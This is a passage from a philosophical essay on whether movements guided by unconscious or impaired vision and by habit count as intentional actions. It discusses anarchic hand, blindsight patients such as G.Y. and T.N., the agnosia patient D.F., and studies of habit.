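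Moro and colleagues' experiment seems to count against this, because VR's hand kept still more often when the object was dangerous. But she could see the blade and the flame, and the sight of a flame may make a hand draw back as automatically as the sight of a handle makes it reach out, without involving her beliefs. Bayne's poisoned doughnut is different because it looks like any other doughnut, so a person avoids it only because of what they have been told. Moro and colleagues did not test anything like this, and they offered VR no rewards.

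An anarchic hand can respond to spoken words. Pacherie mentions a man who grasped an examiner's fingers with his anarchic hand and could not let go, however hard he tried. When the examiner ordered him to let go, he did so at once. His hand responded to the order but not to his own efforts, which supports Bayne's view that the patient's will is cut off from the hand. The case also suggests that someone should test the claim about incentives before philosophers rely on it. An experimenter could show a patient two identical cups, say that one of them contains something disgusting, and see whether the hand avoids it.

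The evidence therefore supports a more modest claim than Bayne's. An anarchic hand is sensitive to its surroundings, and even to the patient's current task, as the errors of Riddoch's patient show. But patients cannot use what they know to hold the hand back, which is Bayne's best reason for denying that they will its movements.

The same test gives a less clear result for utilization behaviour. The man who ate the apple knew that it wasn't his and that he had just eaten, and this didn't stop him either. But Lhermitte's visitor hung up a painting after hearing that he was in a museum, so he could act on something he had been told. He also carried out the several steps this took in a sensible order. If he believed that Lhermitte wanted him to behave as if he were in a museum, and wanted to oblige, he had a reason of the kind Davidson describes. He may have had trouble rejecting the suggestion,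 but hanging the painting was probably an intentional action.

### Whether purposeful guidance is enough

Someone who thinks that purposeful guidance is enough for action would disagree with Bayne about the anarchic hand. Mrs GP's hand found her brother's ice cream and took hold of it, which, unlike a twitch, requires adjusting the hand's path and grip. If any movement guided towards a goal is an action, this was one, whether or not she wanted it.

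But if it was an action, it is hard to say whose it was. Bayne notes that doctors tend to describe the hand as acting, and he suspects they mean that nobody acts. He credits the philosopher Christopher Peacocke with the idea that these are actions without an agent. Accepting this seems to mean admitting that guidance is not enough, because an action is normally something that somebody does. The other possibility is that Mrs GP took the ice cream herself, but unintentionally. On Davidson's account, what she did would then have to be intentional under another description, but she was doing nothing on purpose with her left hand.

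She also fails Anscombe's test. If someone had asked her why she was taking the ice cream, she would have refused the question, because as far as she was concerned she wasn't taking it. The man with the apple accepted the question, though he answered it poorly. So on both Davidson's and Anscombe's accounts, the movements of an anarchic hand are not intentional actions. The hand's movements are guided, which shows that a mechanism in the patient is directing it, but in this case we have good evidence that the patient herself is not directing it.

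Patients with an anarchic hand are aware of what it does and often try to prevent it. *Sense of agency in health and disease*, a 2012 review, describes them as lacking the sense that they willed the movement or can control it. Their other movements still feel voluntary.

Patients with an anarchic hand have lost both control of the hand and the sense of controlling it, so we cannot tell from their cases which loss matters to whether a movement is an action. Their cases therefore don't justify inferring that a movement is not an action whenever the sense of control is missing. To separate the two losses, we would need a patient who could start and stop a movement for her own reasons while feeling that she had nothing to do with it.

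## Blindsight patients who respond to things they report not seeing

Patients with blindsight can respond correctly to things they report not seeing. They control their movements and know that they are making them, whereas a patient with an anarchic hand can see what her hand is doing but cannot control it.

Most visual information travels from the eyes to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. Each half processes the opposite half of the visual field, so someone with damage on the right goes blind in a region to their left, whichever eye they use. Some signals take evolutionarily older routes that bypass this area. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey describes a monkey called Helen, who seemed completely blind after his supervisor, Lawrence Weiskrantz, had removed her primary visual cortex. Humphrey played with her and offered her treats, and within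 a few hours she was reaching for pieces of apple. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoiding obstacles and picking up peanuts.

Helen, a monkey with damage to V1, could not say whether she saw the peanuts. *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, a recent study of monkeys with similar damage, describes this as a central difficulty of such research, because an animal cannot deny seeing what it responds to. Human patients can report what they see, and they often deny seeing things they respond to.

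### Correct guesses

In the early 1970s, researchers began asking patients to guess about things in their blind region. They used forced-choice tests, in which the patient must pick one of the answers offered even if he thinks he has no idea. In 1974, Weiskrantz and his colleagues published their study of a patient known as D.B., who had damage to the right primary visual cortex and reported seeing nothing on his left. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, recounts that D.B. could still tell apart lines at different angles and distinguish an X from an O.

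Weiskrantz later found that D.B. could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, so he had probably been using the angles of the lines rather than recognising shapes. Brogaard (2011), in *Are there unconscious perceptual processes?*, describes one of D.B.'s best scores, 87% correct on 150 presentations of faint striped patches that he could not detect reliably even on his sighted side. But Phillips notes that D.B. seemed to have recovered some ordinary sight by then, and that metal clips in his brain had always prevented doctors from mapping the damage properly.

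G.Y., a much-studied patient, lost almost all of his left primary visual cortex in a traffic accident when he was eight. As a boy he walked into lamp-posts on his right. In a 1997 experiment, Robert Kentridge and colleagues flashed a black circle in his blind region during one of two short intervals, and he had to say which. At the two best locations he was right 98% and 97% of the time. He reported being aware of the circle on only 65% and 62% of trials, so at each location he chose correctly without reporting any awareness on at least 33% of trials.

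T.N. lost his entire visual field. According to *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*, he was 52 when two strokes, 36 days apart, destroyed the visual cortex on both sides. When researchers showed him small white circles at 64 positions, he reported none of them. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues describe their best-known test of him in *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008). They asked him to walk down a long corridor of obstacles without his cane. According to a summary by Hanover College, they told him the corridor was empty. He agreed reluctantly, with Weiskrantz walking behind in case he fell, and went round every box and tripod. Both men were silent, and the researchers found no evidence that T.N. used echoes. In Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind*, de Gelder writes that he did not know he had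 made any special manoeuvres.

### What the patients do intentionally

G.Y. chooses an interval intentionally, because an experimenter has asked him to and he knows that he is guessing. His choice is conscious, though the information that guides it may not be.

Whether G.Y. intentionally picks the interval with the flash is less obvious. Someone who guesses a coin toss correctly does not intentionally pick the right side, because he was just lucky. G.Y. tries to pick the right interval and succeeds far too often for it to be luck. This makes him more like Davidson's man with the carbon paper, so on Davidson's account he can intentionally pick the interval with the flash without knowing that he has. Anscombe would find this harder to accept, because on trials without awareness G.Y. can only learn from the experimenter which interval was the right one.

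Another experiment suggests that G.Y. cannot always use the information as he intends. Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey showed him a striped pattern in the upper or lower part of his visual field and asked him to say where it had not appeared. He did this well on his sighted side, but on his blind side, when the contrast was high, he chose the pattern's location 62% of the time, almost as often as when they asked him to choose it (64%). Since he was trying to pick the empty location, he did not make these errors intentionally.

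T.N.'s detours are different again, because he walked down the corridor intentionally but thought it was empty and did not know he was going round anything. If someone had asked him why he stepped around the tripod, he would have refused Anscombe's question, much as the man at the pump might if asked about his shadow. Vision guided his steps, but he did not intend to avoid the tripod.

### Whether patients act unprompted

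Many researchers say that blindsight patients never act on things in their blind region unless someone prompts them to guess about them. In the standard example, from the psychologist Anthony Marcel, a thirsty patient does not try to reach for a glass of water there. If they are right, visual information from the blind region may not really belong to the patient. Bayne has argued that it isn't available to her at the personal level, and the philosopher Fred Dretske has argued that it cannot give her a reason to do anything.

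The evidence for this claim is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. Phillips points out that patients like D.B. could not recognise a glass in their blind region anyway, because they cannot see shapes there. Most patients also have a sighted side that serves them far better, so they have little reason to rely on the blind one. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, treats obstacle avoidance as an exception, since nobody sets it as a task. This is true of T.N. in one sense, because the researchers did not ask him to avoid anything, though they had to persuade him to walk.

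However, T.N. does not seem to use this ability much outside the laboratory. *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* reports that years later he was still using a cane. This is weak evidence that he never avoids things without it, since he could sensibly carry a cane even if he sometimes did. In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau say only that there is no evidence of patients using their blind region in everyday life, which is a safer claim than that they never use it.

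Even if patients rarely act unprompted, they may still experience something. Phillips notes that people hear the hum of a computer fan without acting on it. People also don't reach for things they doubt are there, so a patient who dimly experienced something but did not trust the experience would behave much like one who experienced nothing. Phillips makes the same argument about patients' reports, using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence.

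### Sensitivity and response criterion

Suppose a patient has to say whether a faint light appeared. On every trial his visual system produces some activity, which varies at random. It averages 0 when there is no light and 2 when there is, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. His sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so here it is 2. His response criterion is the lowest level of activity at which he says "yes".

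If he sets the criterion at 1, halfway between the averages, he will report 84% of the lights and say "yes" by mistake on 16% of the blank trials. If he is more cautious and sets it at 3, he will report only 16% of the lights and almost never say "yes" to a blank. A doctor would probably conclude that he was nearly blind. If the experimenter instead gives him two intervals, one with the light and one without, and asks which had the light, he no longer needs a criterion, because he can choose the interval with more activity. He will be right 92% of the time, even though his vision is no better than before.

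Paul Azzopardi and Cowey found a difference of this kind in G.Y. in 1998. Researchers measure the criterion from the halfway point, so the two criteria in the example count as 0 and 2. G.Y.'s criterion was 1.867 when he had to say yes or no, and about 0 when he had to choose between two intervals. For moving stimuli, this change was enough to explain why he did so much better on forced-choice tests.

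Signal detection theory does not determine whether the patient experiences the light on trials when the activity falls short of his criterion. He may have a faint experience that he doesn't count as seeing, or no experience at all.

### Phillips's case for degraded conscious vision

Phillips argues that blindsight patients have visual experiences in the blind region, but ones so poor and strange that patients usually deny seeing anything. He thinks this is the simpler explanation because it needs only one visual signal and a cautious criterion for reporting it, while the usual view adds a second, unconscious signal. If he is right, patients should acknowledge some awareness when the question encourages them to be less cautious, and report more awareness when they perform better.

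Good evidence supports the first prediction. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth showed G.Y. bright spots and told him to press a button when he saw something. He pressed for almost none of the spots in his blind region. When they told him instead to press if he was aware of something, he pressed for spots across large parts of that region.

Morten Overgaard and colleagues tested both predictions on a woman known as G.R. When she had to say whether she had seen a figure, she often guessed correctly about figures she said she had not seen. They then gave her four options: "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". On this scale, her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, in the same way on her blind and sighted sides. Overgaard concluded that all her success above chance seemed to depend on vague but conscious vision.

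The strangeness of the experience could explain why patients deny having it. G.Y. could tell red from blue 92% of the time, but when he closed his eyes and opened them after the colour had appeared, he scored 48%, no better than chance. He was apparently responding to a sudden change and not to the colour itself. He has compared moving things to a black shadow on a black background, and he once said his awareness of some faint stimuli should score "minus one or minus two". Phillips takes this to mean that some of what G.Y. calls unawareness is very dim awareness. Phillips also suggests that G.Y., who has been a famous research subject for decades and reads the papers about himself, may be reluctant to say that he sees.

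Persaud and Cowey's experiment is harder for Phillips to explain, because if G.Y. experienced the pattern, he should have been able to choose the other location. Phillips replies that when G.Y. was not confident that he had seen the pattern, as was usually the case, he may have chosen whichever location gave the stronger impression. This would produce the result, but it is an odd strategy for someone who has to pick the empty location.

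### Michel and Lau's reply

Michel and Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast, high-contrast movement, but they dispute whether this awareness explains what patients can do. A vague sense that something happened is not enough to judge which way a line was tilted. They add that one patient, whom Phillips cites in his favour, reported awareness more than half the time in tasks where she performed at chance, so her awareness did not help her in those tasks.

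Their point is weaker for some tasks than for others. G.Y. said that red gave him a stronger feeling than green, so he could have told the two apart by the strength of the feeling, without experiencing any colour. It is harder to see how the strength of a feeling would reveal the direction of movement or the tilt of a line.

Their best evidence is a 2011 experiment in which Persaud, Lau and others showed G.Y. weaker stimuli on his sighted side, so that he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the sighted side and 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers on both sides, so he does not seem to have been generally more cautious about the blind side. But his bets matched his correct answers less well on the blind side, which suggests that he was less able to tell which of his guesses were right.

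Phillips had already argued that equal scores do not show equal vision. A colour-blind driver can recognise a red traffic light by its position as reliably as others do by its colour. G.Y. might likewise rely on a different kind of experience on each side of his visual field, and call only the more familiar kind "seeing". Michel and Lau think this assumes the hidden experiences rather than showing that they exist. They also argue that if the experiences were only unfamiliar, G.Y. should have learned to judge them better after years of testing. But Brogaard describes a study in which patients practised for three months, and both their accuracy and their reported awareness increased.

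A deeper disagreement is about what the criterion is. Phillips treats it as a rule for answering, so changing it does not change the experience. Michel and Lau think there is also a perceptual criterion, a level of activity below which people experience nothing, however willing they are to say "yes". They point out that cells that respond to elephants occasionally fire when no elephant is present, but people do not have faint experiences of elephants all day. Brain damage might leave signals in the blind region below this level but still strong enough to guide a guess. In support, they cite studies in which altering activity in the visual areas of mice changed the animals' apparent criterion with little effect on their sensitivity.

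This is a real possibility, and it removes much of the advantage of Phillips's simpler theory, but it does not show that G.Y.'s own caution is perceptual. The results with still images are hard for both sides to explain. G.Y. was more sensitive to these images in forced-choice tests than in yes-or-no tests, even after researchers allowed for his cautious criterion. Phillips suggests that G.Y.'s criterion shifts from trial to trial because he has had no everyday practice with his blind side. Michel and Lau ask why the criterion would then be steady for moving stimuli, and suggest that it is because he experiences them.

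In *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, Brogaard and Gatzia also argue against Phillips that forced-choice tests already control for a cautious criterion. The tests do control for this, but they show only that G.Y. can tell the stimuli apart, which Phillips accepts, and not whether he experiences them. Brogaard and Gatzia's stronger argument is that some of the awareness patients report may not be visual. Someone could feel or know that something has happened without any visual experience of it.

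Research since 2025 has not settled the matter. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* takes Phillips's view seriously because blindsight seems to disappear when patients can report degrees of awareness, but it allows that unconscious perception may occur. *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, a mouse study, still treats blindsight as a way to compare conscious with unconscious vision. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* counts even a vague awareness of "something" as visual awareness, which Brogaard and Gatzia would not. Phillips argues in *Better methods won't achieve consensus* that better tests cannot end the dispute until researchers agree on how sensitivity and criterion relate to consciousness.

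### Action under each reading

If Phillips is right, G.Y. chooses the correct interval because he dimly experiences the flash. His choice would then be an ordinary intentional action guided by very poor conscious vision, and it would not support the idea that unconscious vision can guide action. Zięba (2024), in *Unconscious Perception, Action, and the Problem of Attribution*, notes that Phillips can accept that genuine perception guides action in such cases while doubting that the perception is unconscious.

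If Phillips is wrong, G.Y. acts intentionally on information he does not experience on at least some trials. This would refute the view that people must experience whatever guides their intentional actions. It would not show that someone could act with no experience at all, because G.Y. is awake, understands the request and knows he is answering it.

The evidence favours Phillips's view for moving stimuli, which G.Y. often reports noticing. The question is open for faint or still stimuli, though the 2011 experiment gives some support to Michel and Lau. Most of this evidence comes from a few patients, and G.Y. may be unusual even among them.

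Phillips's account is more speculative when applied to T.N. Phillips would have to say that T.N. dimly experienced the boxes while believing the corridor was empty. That is possible, since T.N. had little reason to trust such experiences after researchers told him that nothing was there. But even if he experienced the boxes, he did not know he was avoiding them, so his detours were still not intentional.

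## A patient who could grasp shapes she could not recognise

Unlike blindsight patients, who often guess well, a woman whom researchers call D.F. guesses badly about the shapes of objects in plain view. But when she reaches for an object, she opens and turns her hand to fit it.

Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) describe the patient's case in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*. In 1988, when she was 34, she was showering in a newly renovated cottage when carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed her. After she came out of a coma, she could not recognise common objects, or even her husband and friends, by sight. She had visual form agnosia, an inability to recognise shape and orientation by sight although more basic vision remains. She could still see colours and textures, but could not tell a square block of wood from an oblong one with the same surface area.

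### The posting task

Whitwell, Milner and colleagues recall in *DF's Visual Brain in Action* that people who met D.F. noticed how well she moved around cluttered rooms. When an examiner held up a pencil, she could not say how it was tilted, but she turned her hand correctly to take it. Researchers then tested this ability formally.

*How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) describes the best-known test. The experimenters placed an upright disc in front of D.F. and set a large slot in it at different angles, in random order. When she tried to report the angle, in words or otherwise, her answers bore little or no relation to it. But she could easily post a card through the slot from an arm's length away. Video recordings showed her hand starting to turn the right way as soon as it left the starting position, so she was not feeling for the slot or correcting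 herself at the last moment.

A second experiment tested whether D.F. simply had trouble putting the slot's angle into words. She held the card and tried to turn it to match the slot while keeping her arm still. She could not do this either, though she turned the same card accurately when she was trying to put it through the slot.

Her grasping showed the same contrast. People spread their finger and thumb apart as they reach for something, and spread them further for wider objects. D.F. did this with blocks that she could not tell apart. When she had to show a block's width with her finger and thumb without reaching for it, her estimates were unrelated to the width.

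The caution that Phillips finds in blindsight patients cannot explain D.F.'s failure to match the slot, because she had to choose some angle rather than decide whether to say "yes". Even a faint impression of the right angle should have improved her answers.

### Two streams

In 1992, Goodale and Milner proposed that D.F. had lost one of two visual systems. Signals leave the primary visual cortex along two main routes. On their account, the ventral stream, which runs to the lower part of the temporal lobe, supports recognition, memory and conscious perception. The dorsal stream, which runs to the back of the parietal lobe, guides movements as people make them.

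Brain scans broadly fit this account. D.F. has lost the shape-processing part of the ventral stream on both sides of her brain, but an area of the dorsal stream involved in grasping is still active when she picks things up. Damage to the dorsal stream can have the opposite effect. Milner describes a patient, R.V., who had optic ataxia, a difficulty in using vision to direct movements. She could tell irregular flat shapes apart but placed her fingers on them so badly that they often slipped from her grasp, whereas D.F. held the shapes securely but could not tell them apart.

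D.F.'s ability has limits that suggest what the dorsal stream can do alone. When experimenters showed her an object, took it away and asked her two seconds later to reach as if it were still there, her grip no longer reflected its width. Healthy people can still match their grip to the object's width after 30 seconds. When she had to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded on about half of the trials and was almost always about 90 degrees out on the rest. She seemed to use the angle of one line rather than the whole shape. Milner concludes that the dorsal stream works mainly in the present and needs help from the ventral stream with more complex tasks.

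Milner and Goodale also claim that processing in the dorsal stream does not contribute to what people experience. In *Is Vision for Action Unconscious?*, Wu describes how the philosopher Andy Clark used their work to argue against the common assumption that visual experience controls people's fine movements. If Clark is right, someone who picks up a cup may consciously see it without that experience setting the width of her grip.

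### Whether touch explains D.F.'s grasping

D.F. touches an object whenever she picks it up, but not when she estimates its width. Schenk (2012), in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF*, argued that this could explain why she grasps so much better than she estimates. She might use what she feels at the end of one grasp to adjust the next, and so make up for her poor vision.

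Schenk tested this with a mirror. D.F. saw the reflection of a cylinder and reached behind the mirror to where it appeared to be. She grasped normally when a matching cylinder was there, but when nothing was there, her grip no longer depended on the size of the cylinder she saw.

Whitwell, Milner and their colleagues replied with an experiment in which D.F. always took hold of a 4.8 cm wide cylinder behind the mirror. The cylinder she saw was 3.5, 4.8 or 6 cm wide, so she could not learn its size by touch. She still opened her hand 0.22 mm wider for each extra millimetre of visible width. The 24 healthy women in the comparison group averaged 0.40 mm, but they varied enough that the difference was not statistically significant. In another test, D.F. picked up each block just after estimating its width, and her estimates remained unreliable.

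These results are strong evidence against Schenk's explanation, but they do not explain why D.F. failed when there was nothing for her fingers to touch. Whitwell and colleagues suggest that the dorsal stream guides a grasp properly only if the hand touches something at the end, and that otherwise people mime a grasp, which requires the ventral stream. In Schenk's experiment, healthy people who reached for the missing cylinder adjusted their grip much as they do when they estimate width, which supports this idea. However, the idea was added to the original theory in response to a result the theory had not predicted.

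The cylinders also had a weakness, because the wider ones were larger overall. D.F. could estimate their widths, though less well than the healthy women, so she may have adjusted her grip to a difference in size that she could see. The blocks of equal surface area are better evidence. For each extra millimetre of block width, she opened her hand 0.38 mm wider when grasping but only 0.06 mm wider when estimating, and her estimates were no better than chance.

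### Comparisons with healthy people

D.F.'s movements are not completely normal. In their review, Whitwell and colleagues discuss a study by Himmelbach and others that compared her early results with those of 20 new healthy participants. She adjusted her grip to the blocks normally, but posted the card slightly less accurately than they did and placed her fingers less well on irregular shapes. The gap between her movements and her reports was still far larger than theirs.

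She also has some damage to her parietal lobes. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, note that she reaches and grasps poorly when the target is away from the centre of her vision. They suggest either that these movements need the ventral stream or that D.F. also has some optic ataxia. Either possibility makes her a less clear example of what the dorsal stream does alone. This matters less to the philosophy of action, because she still uses information about shape that she cannot report, whichever pathway carries it.

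### Whether vision for action is unconscious

D.F. says she cannot see the angle of the slot, and many philosophers and scientists have concluded that the vision guiding her hand is unconscious. Brogaard (2011), in *Conscious Vision for Action Versus Unconscious Vision for Action?*, defends that conclusion. Brogaard accepts that conscious vision can affect movement, since optical illusions sometimes change how people grasp things. But she argues that the dorsal stream's own representations, which guide the details of a movement, are never conscious.

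Brogaard argues that people experience something only if they can access it cognitively, for example by retrieving it from short-term memory, and that they have no such access to the representations that guide their movements. Part of her evidence comes from experiments in which an object suddenly moved while healthy people were reaching for it. They adjusted their reach within about 100 milliseconds but took about 420 milliseconds to signal that they had noticed by saying "Tah!" This suggests that the adjustment does not depend on an experience they can report. It is weaker evidence that they did not experience the movement sooner, because noticing an experience and speaking both take time.

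Wu disagrees with Brogaard's conclusion, and with his own earlier defence of "zombie" action, meaning action guided by unconscious vision. He argues that people can report a visual experience only if they can attend to it and make a judgement about it. According to Milner and Goodale's theory, such judgements depend on the ventral stream. When D.F. says that she does not see the angle, she may therefore be right about what is missing from her ventral stream, but her report is not evidence about the dorsal stream. Wu compares this to judging from another room whether your keys are on the dining table.

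This is a good reason not to treat D.F.'s denial as decisive. But the argument relies on the streams being sharply separated, and Milner describes signals passing between them in both directions. The more information the dorsal stream passes on, the more D.F.'s reports could reveal about it.

Wu adds that Brogaard's link between experience and access is hard to test, because researchers who remove a person's access to a state also lose their usual way of finding out whether the person experiences it. He asks philosophers to consider a different principle, that any visual state guiding an intentional action is conscious. On this principle, D.F. would experience the angle of the slot in some way, though she could neither describe nor match it. Wu does not claim to have proved the principle. It also cannot help to decide whether intentional action needs experience, because it rules out in advance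 any intentional action guided by unconscious vision.

D.F.'s case more securely shows that visual information can guide an action without being available for report or reasoning. It leaves open whether she has an experience she cannot report.

### Who controls the movement

Whatever D.F. experiences, she posts the card intentionally. She understands the request, knows there is a slot and could answer Anscombe's question "Why?" while her hand was moving. This makes her unlike T.N., the blindsight patient who walked round obstacles in a corridor he believed was empty. D.F. doesn't know the angle at which she is fitting the card, so her action is intentional under the description "posting the card", and probably "turning the card to fit", but not "turning the card 40 degrees to the left".

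On one view, the conscious agent chooses a target and a type of action, and unconscious vision works out the details of the movement. Goodale and others have compared the dorsal stream to a semi-autonomous robot working for a human operator. Acosta Navas (2012), in *Perception, Content and Action*, objects that this leaves the bodily part of an action to subpersonal mechanisms, which makes it hard to explain how the person herself can be answerable for how well her movements suit her surroundings and her intention.

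According to *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds*, D.F. grasps objects skilfully but has trouble choosing the part that suits their use, such as the handle of a hammer. Recognising an object and knowing what one wants to do with it therefore affect the details of the grasp as well as the choice of target, so choosing and moving are less separate than the comparison suggests.

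Phillips argues that the visual information guiding D.F.'s grip belongs to a subsystem and not to D.F. herself. If so, her case does not show a person perceiving unconsciously. Shepherd and Mylopoulos, in *Unconscious Perception and Central Coordinating Agency*, reply that Phillips is too quick to infer that what is automatic is not the agent's. A person who reaches for a cup usually intends to reach for it but not to move at a particular speed. The speed is automatic, but it is still a feature of her intentional action.

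They propose that a representation belongs to the agent if she can exploit it to guide her behaviour. She can exploit it, in their sense, when it tends to contribute to her control of that behaviour, partly because it responds coherently to the other states involved in that control, such as her intentions, or because they respond to it. This sufficient condition does not mention experience.

An experiment by Pisella and colleagues in 2000 seemed to show that the dorsal stream operates regardless of people's intentions. Participants pointed at a target that sometimes jumped to one side. The experimenters told one group to follow it and the other to stop moving. Some people in the second group still followed the target when they were moving fast, and the researchers called the dorsal stream an "automatic pilot".

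Shepherd and Mylopoulos point out that these corrections occurred in 9% of cases in the group told to stop and 30% in the group told to follow, so the instruction made a difference. In a later study by Cameron and colleagues, people followed the jump in 36% of cases when told to stop, but in only 7% when told to ignore it and keep reaching for the original position.

These results show that what people intend affects the corrections, but not that every correction fits their intention. Shepherd and Mylopoulos suggest that those who failed to stop had decided to reach quickly and had not yet updated their intention. That is possible, but they infer this strategy from the results.

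Their evidence from eye movements is better. Endrass and colleagues told people to look away from a circle, towards the matching position on the other side of the screen. Participants failed to report about 60% of their errors but quickly corrected 89% of these. The circle alone cannot explain why they looked away from it, so these corrections seem to have served the participants' intention. In another study, which recorded muscle activity, people often corrected a false start on the wrong button while confident they had not made one.

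The condition also has to exclude the anarchic hand, whose movements can depend on the patient's task. Shepherd and Mylopoulos can say that these movements are not part of the patient's control over her behaviour, but this assumes that we already know which movements she controls. Their condition can therefore help show that visual information belongs to someone who is acting, but we cannot use it to determine whether she is acting.

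D.F.'s case avoids this problem because she is clearly the one posting the card. When she intends to post it, the angle of the slot affects how she turns her hand, which helps her do what she intends. That is a good reason to count the guidance as hers. But she cannot use the same information when she intends to match the angle, and she loses information about an object's width within two seconds of its removal. If she began to post the card, stopped and felt how her hand had turned, she might work out the angle of the slot, but only by inferring it from her own movement.

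## Habits and practised skills carried out without attention

D.F. is at least thinking about posting the card, even though she cannot report the angle of the slot. Healthy people do many practised things while thinking about something else. The philosopher David Armstrong's 1981 essay *What Is Consciousness?* describes a long-distance lorry driver who "comes to" late at night and realises that he has been driving for some time without being aware of it. He must have seen the road, because he stayed on it. The woman who reaches her front door with no memory of the drive home is much like him, and it is not obvious what either of them lacked while driving.

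### What the driver lacks

Armstrong distinguished perceiving the world from being aware of one's own perceptions, which he called introspective consciousness. His driver sees a bend and steers round it but isn't aware of seeing it. Philosophers disagree about whether he experiences the bend. Some hold that a perception is an experience only if the person is aware of having it, which implies that the driver doesn't experience the bend. On Block's view, he may experience it without having access to it. Daniel Dennett suggested in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that such drivers are conscious of the road throughout but forget each moment almost at once.

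It is fairly clear that the driver pays little attention to the road, although she remains ready to take over if something unexpected happens. Her inability to remember the drive is weak evidence of inattention, because people remember little of any uneventful journey, including the parts they attended to.

Sleep researchers question patients immediately after an episode, and they could similarly interrupt a driver at random moments to ask what she was experiencing. But the question would draw her attention to the road. If she then described the car in front, we could not tell whether she had experienced it before the question or only began to when asked.

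So the case doesn't show that the driver had no experience of the road. Even if she had none, she was having other experiences while she planned dinner or went over an argument in her head. She would then resemble a blindsight patient, who may not experience what guides his choice but is otherwise fully conscious.

### The devaluation test

Doing something absent-mindedly is not the same as doing it out of habit. Bermúdez and Felletti (2021), in *Introduction*, an overview of recent work on habitual action, define habits as dispositions to produce well-practised behaviour when familiar cues are present. In outcome devaluation tests, experimenters put rats off the food they are working for to see whether the cue, rather than the goal, now drives the behaviour.

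Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then put some rats off the food they had worked for by injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate it. They put other rats off the free food instead. When the rats next had access to the lever, it no longer produced food, and those put off the food they had worked for pressed it less than the others.

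No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing the lever led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing the lever produces this food and that this food is now disgusting. That is very like having a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 food rewards by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500. After he devalued the food, the first group pressed less, but the second group pressed as much as rats that still liked it. Long practice seemed to have turned an action done for its outcome into a response to the lever. But rats that choose between two levers, each producing a different food, tend to press less for a devalued food even after long training.

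Researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect of long practice in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had volunteers press buttons for snacks, then eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had practised for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had practised for three days did not. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits by longer training, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's result. In 2022 Eva Pool and colleagues reported a joint study by four laboratories in which the amount of training had no overall effect.

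A few days of pressing buttons may be too little to form a habit, or people in a laboratory may think too carefully about what they are doing. Robert Hardwick and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in 2019. People in their study practised one set of responses for several days and then learned a new set. They fell back on the old responses when they had to answer very quickly, but not when they had more time.

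Researchers can also study habits people already have. Di Nucci (2013), in *Mindlessness*, describes an experiment in which Neal, Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they said they disliked it, while people without the habit ate more of the fresh. The habitual eaters also ate more of the fresh when they were in a meeting room or had to use their non-dominant hand. This is good evidence that the familiar setting and movement kept them eating. The test is looser than the one with rats because the researchers did not create the habit and could not control what else the habitual eaters had in common.

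Most everyday habits lead to something the person still wants. A driver heading home on an ordinary evening wants to get there, so she would take the same route whether habit or her goal was guiding her, and only a change of plan would show which it was. The test also doesn't settle whether a habitual act is intentional, since someone who keeps eating stale popcorn out of habit isn't eating it by accident.

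### Changing gear without deciding to

A driver slows for a roundabout while still thinking about dinner, presses the clutch and moves the lever from fourth gear to third. Most people would probably say that she changed gear intentionally, and *Mind Out of Action* (Di Nucci, 2008) reports a survey in which people widely shared this intuition about automatic actions. But the driver does not seem to have formed any intention to change gear.

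Habitual action poses a challenge for the causal theory of action, which says that a suitable mental state must cause whatever a person does intentionally. Felletti (2023), in *Habitual Actions and Intentionality*, connects the recent debate about habit with this challenge. When people act out of habit, they typically don't have in mind what they are doing, so their beliefs, desires and intentions seem to play no significant role. Yet Felletti thinks there are good reasons to count habitual acts as actions rather than mere behaviour.

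A causal theorist could deny that the driver changed gear intentionally. According to Douskos's *Habit and Intention* (2017), Wu seems to accept this conclusion about habitual acts. Others have instead given up the causal theory.

In *Habits in action*, Pollard (2002) defines habitual action as repeated behaviour that involves no deliberation or trying but remains under the person's control. People can override a habit for a good reason or on a whim, but they cannot hold back a knee-jerk reflex. A driver who changes gear out of habit could have left the car in fourth, so changing gear was her action and she can be held responsible for it. Pollard argues that people who act out of habit often act rationally without acting for a reason. Douskos notes that Pollard's later work argues that habitual acts are typically intentional.

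However, the power to intervene is not enough to make something an action. Lumer (2017), in *Automatic Actions*, points out that people can control their breathing at will, but they do not ordinarily breathe intentionally. Pollard later suggested that habitual acts acquire a purpose of their own through repetition. That would distinguish changing gear from breathing, but Bermúdez and Felletti object that he does not clearly explain where this purpose comes from.

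Di Nucci also rejects the causal theory. He argues that its defenders posit unconscious beliefs and desires because the theory requires them, not because there is evidence for them. In his 2008 thesis he proposes that people do something intentionally if and only if they are guiding it. The driver would push harder if the lever stuck, so on this view she is guiding the gear change and does it intentionally, whatever caused her to begin.

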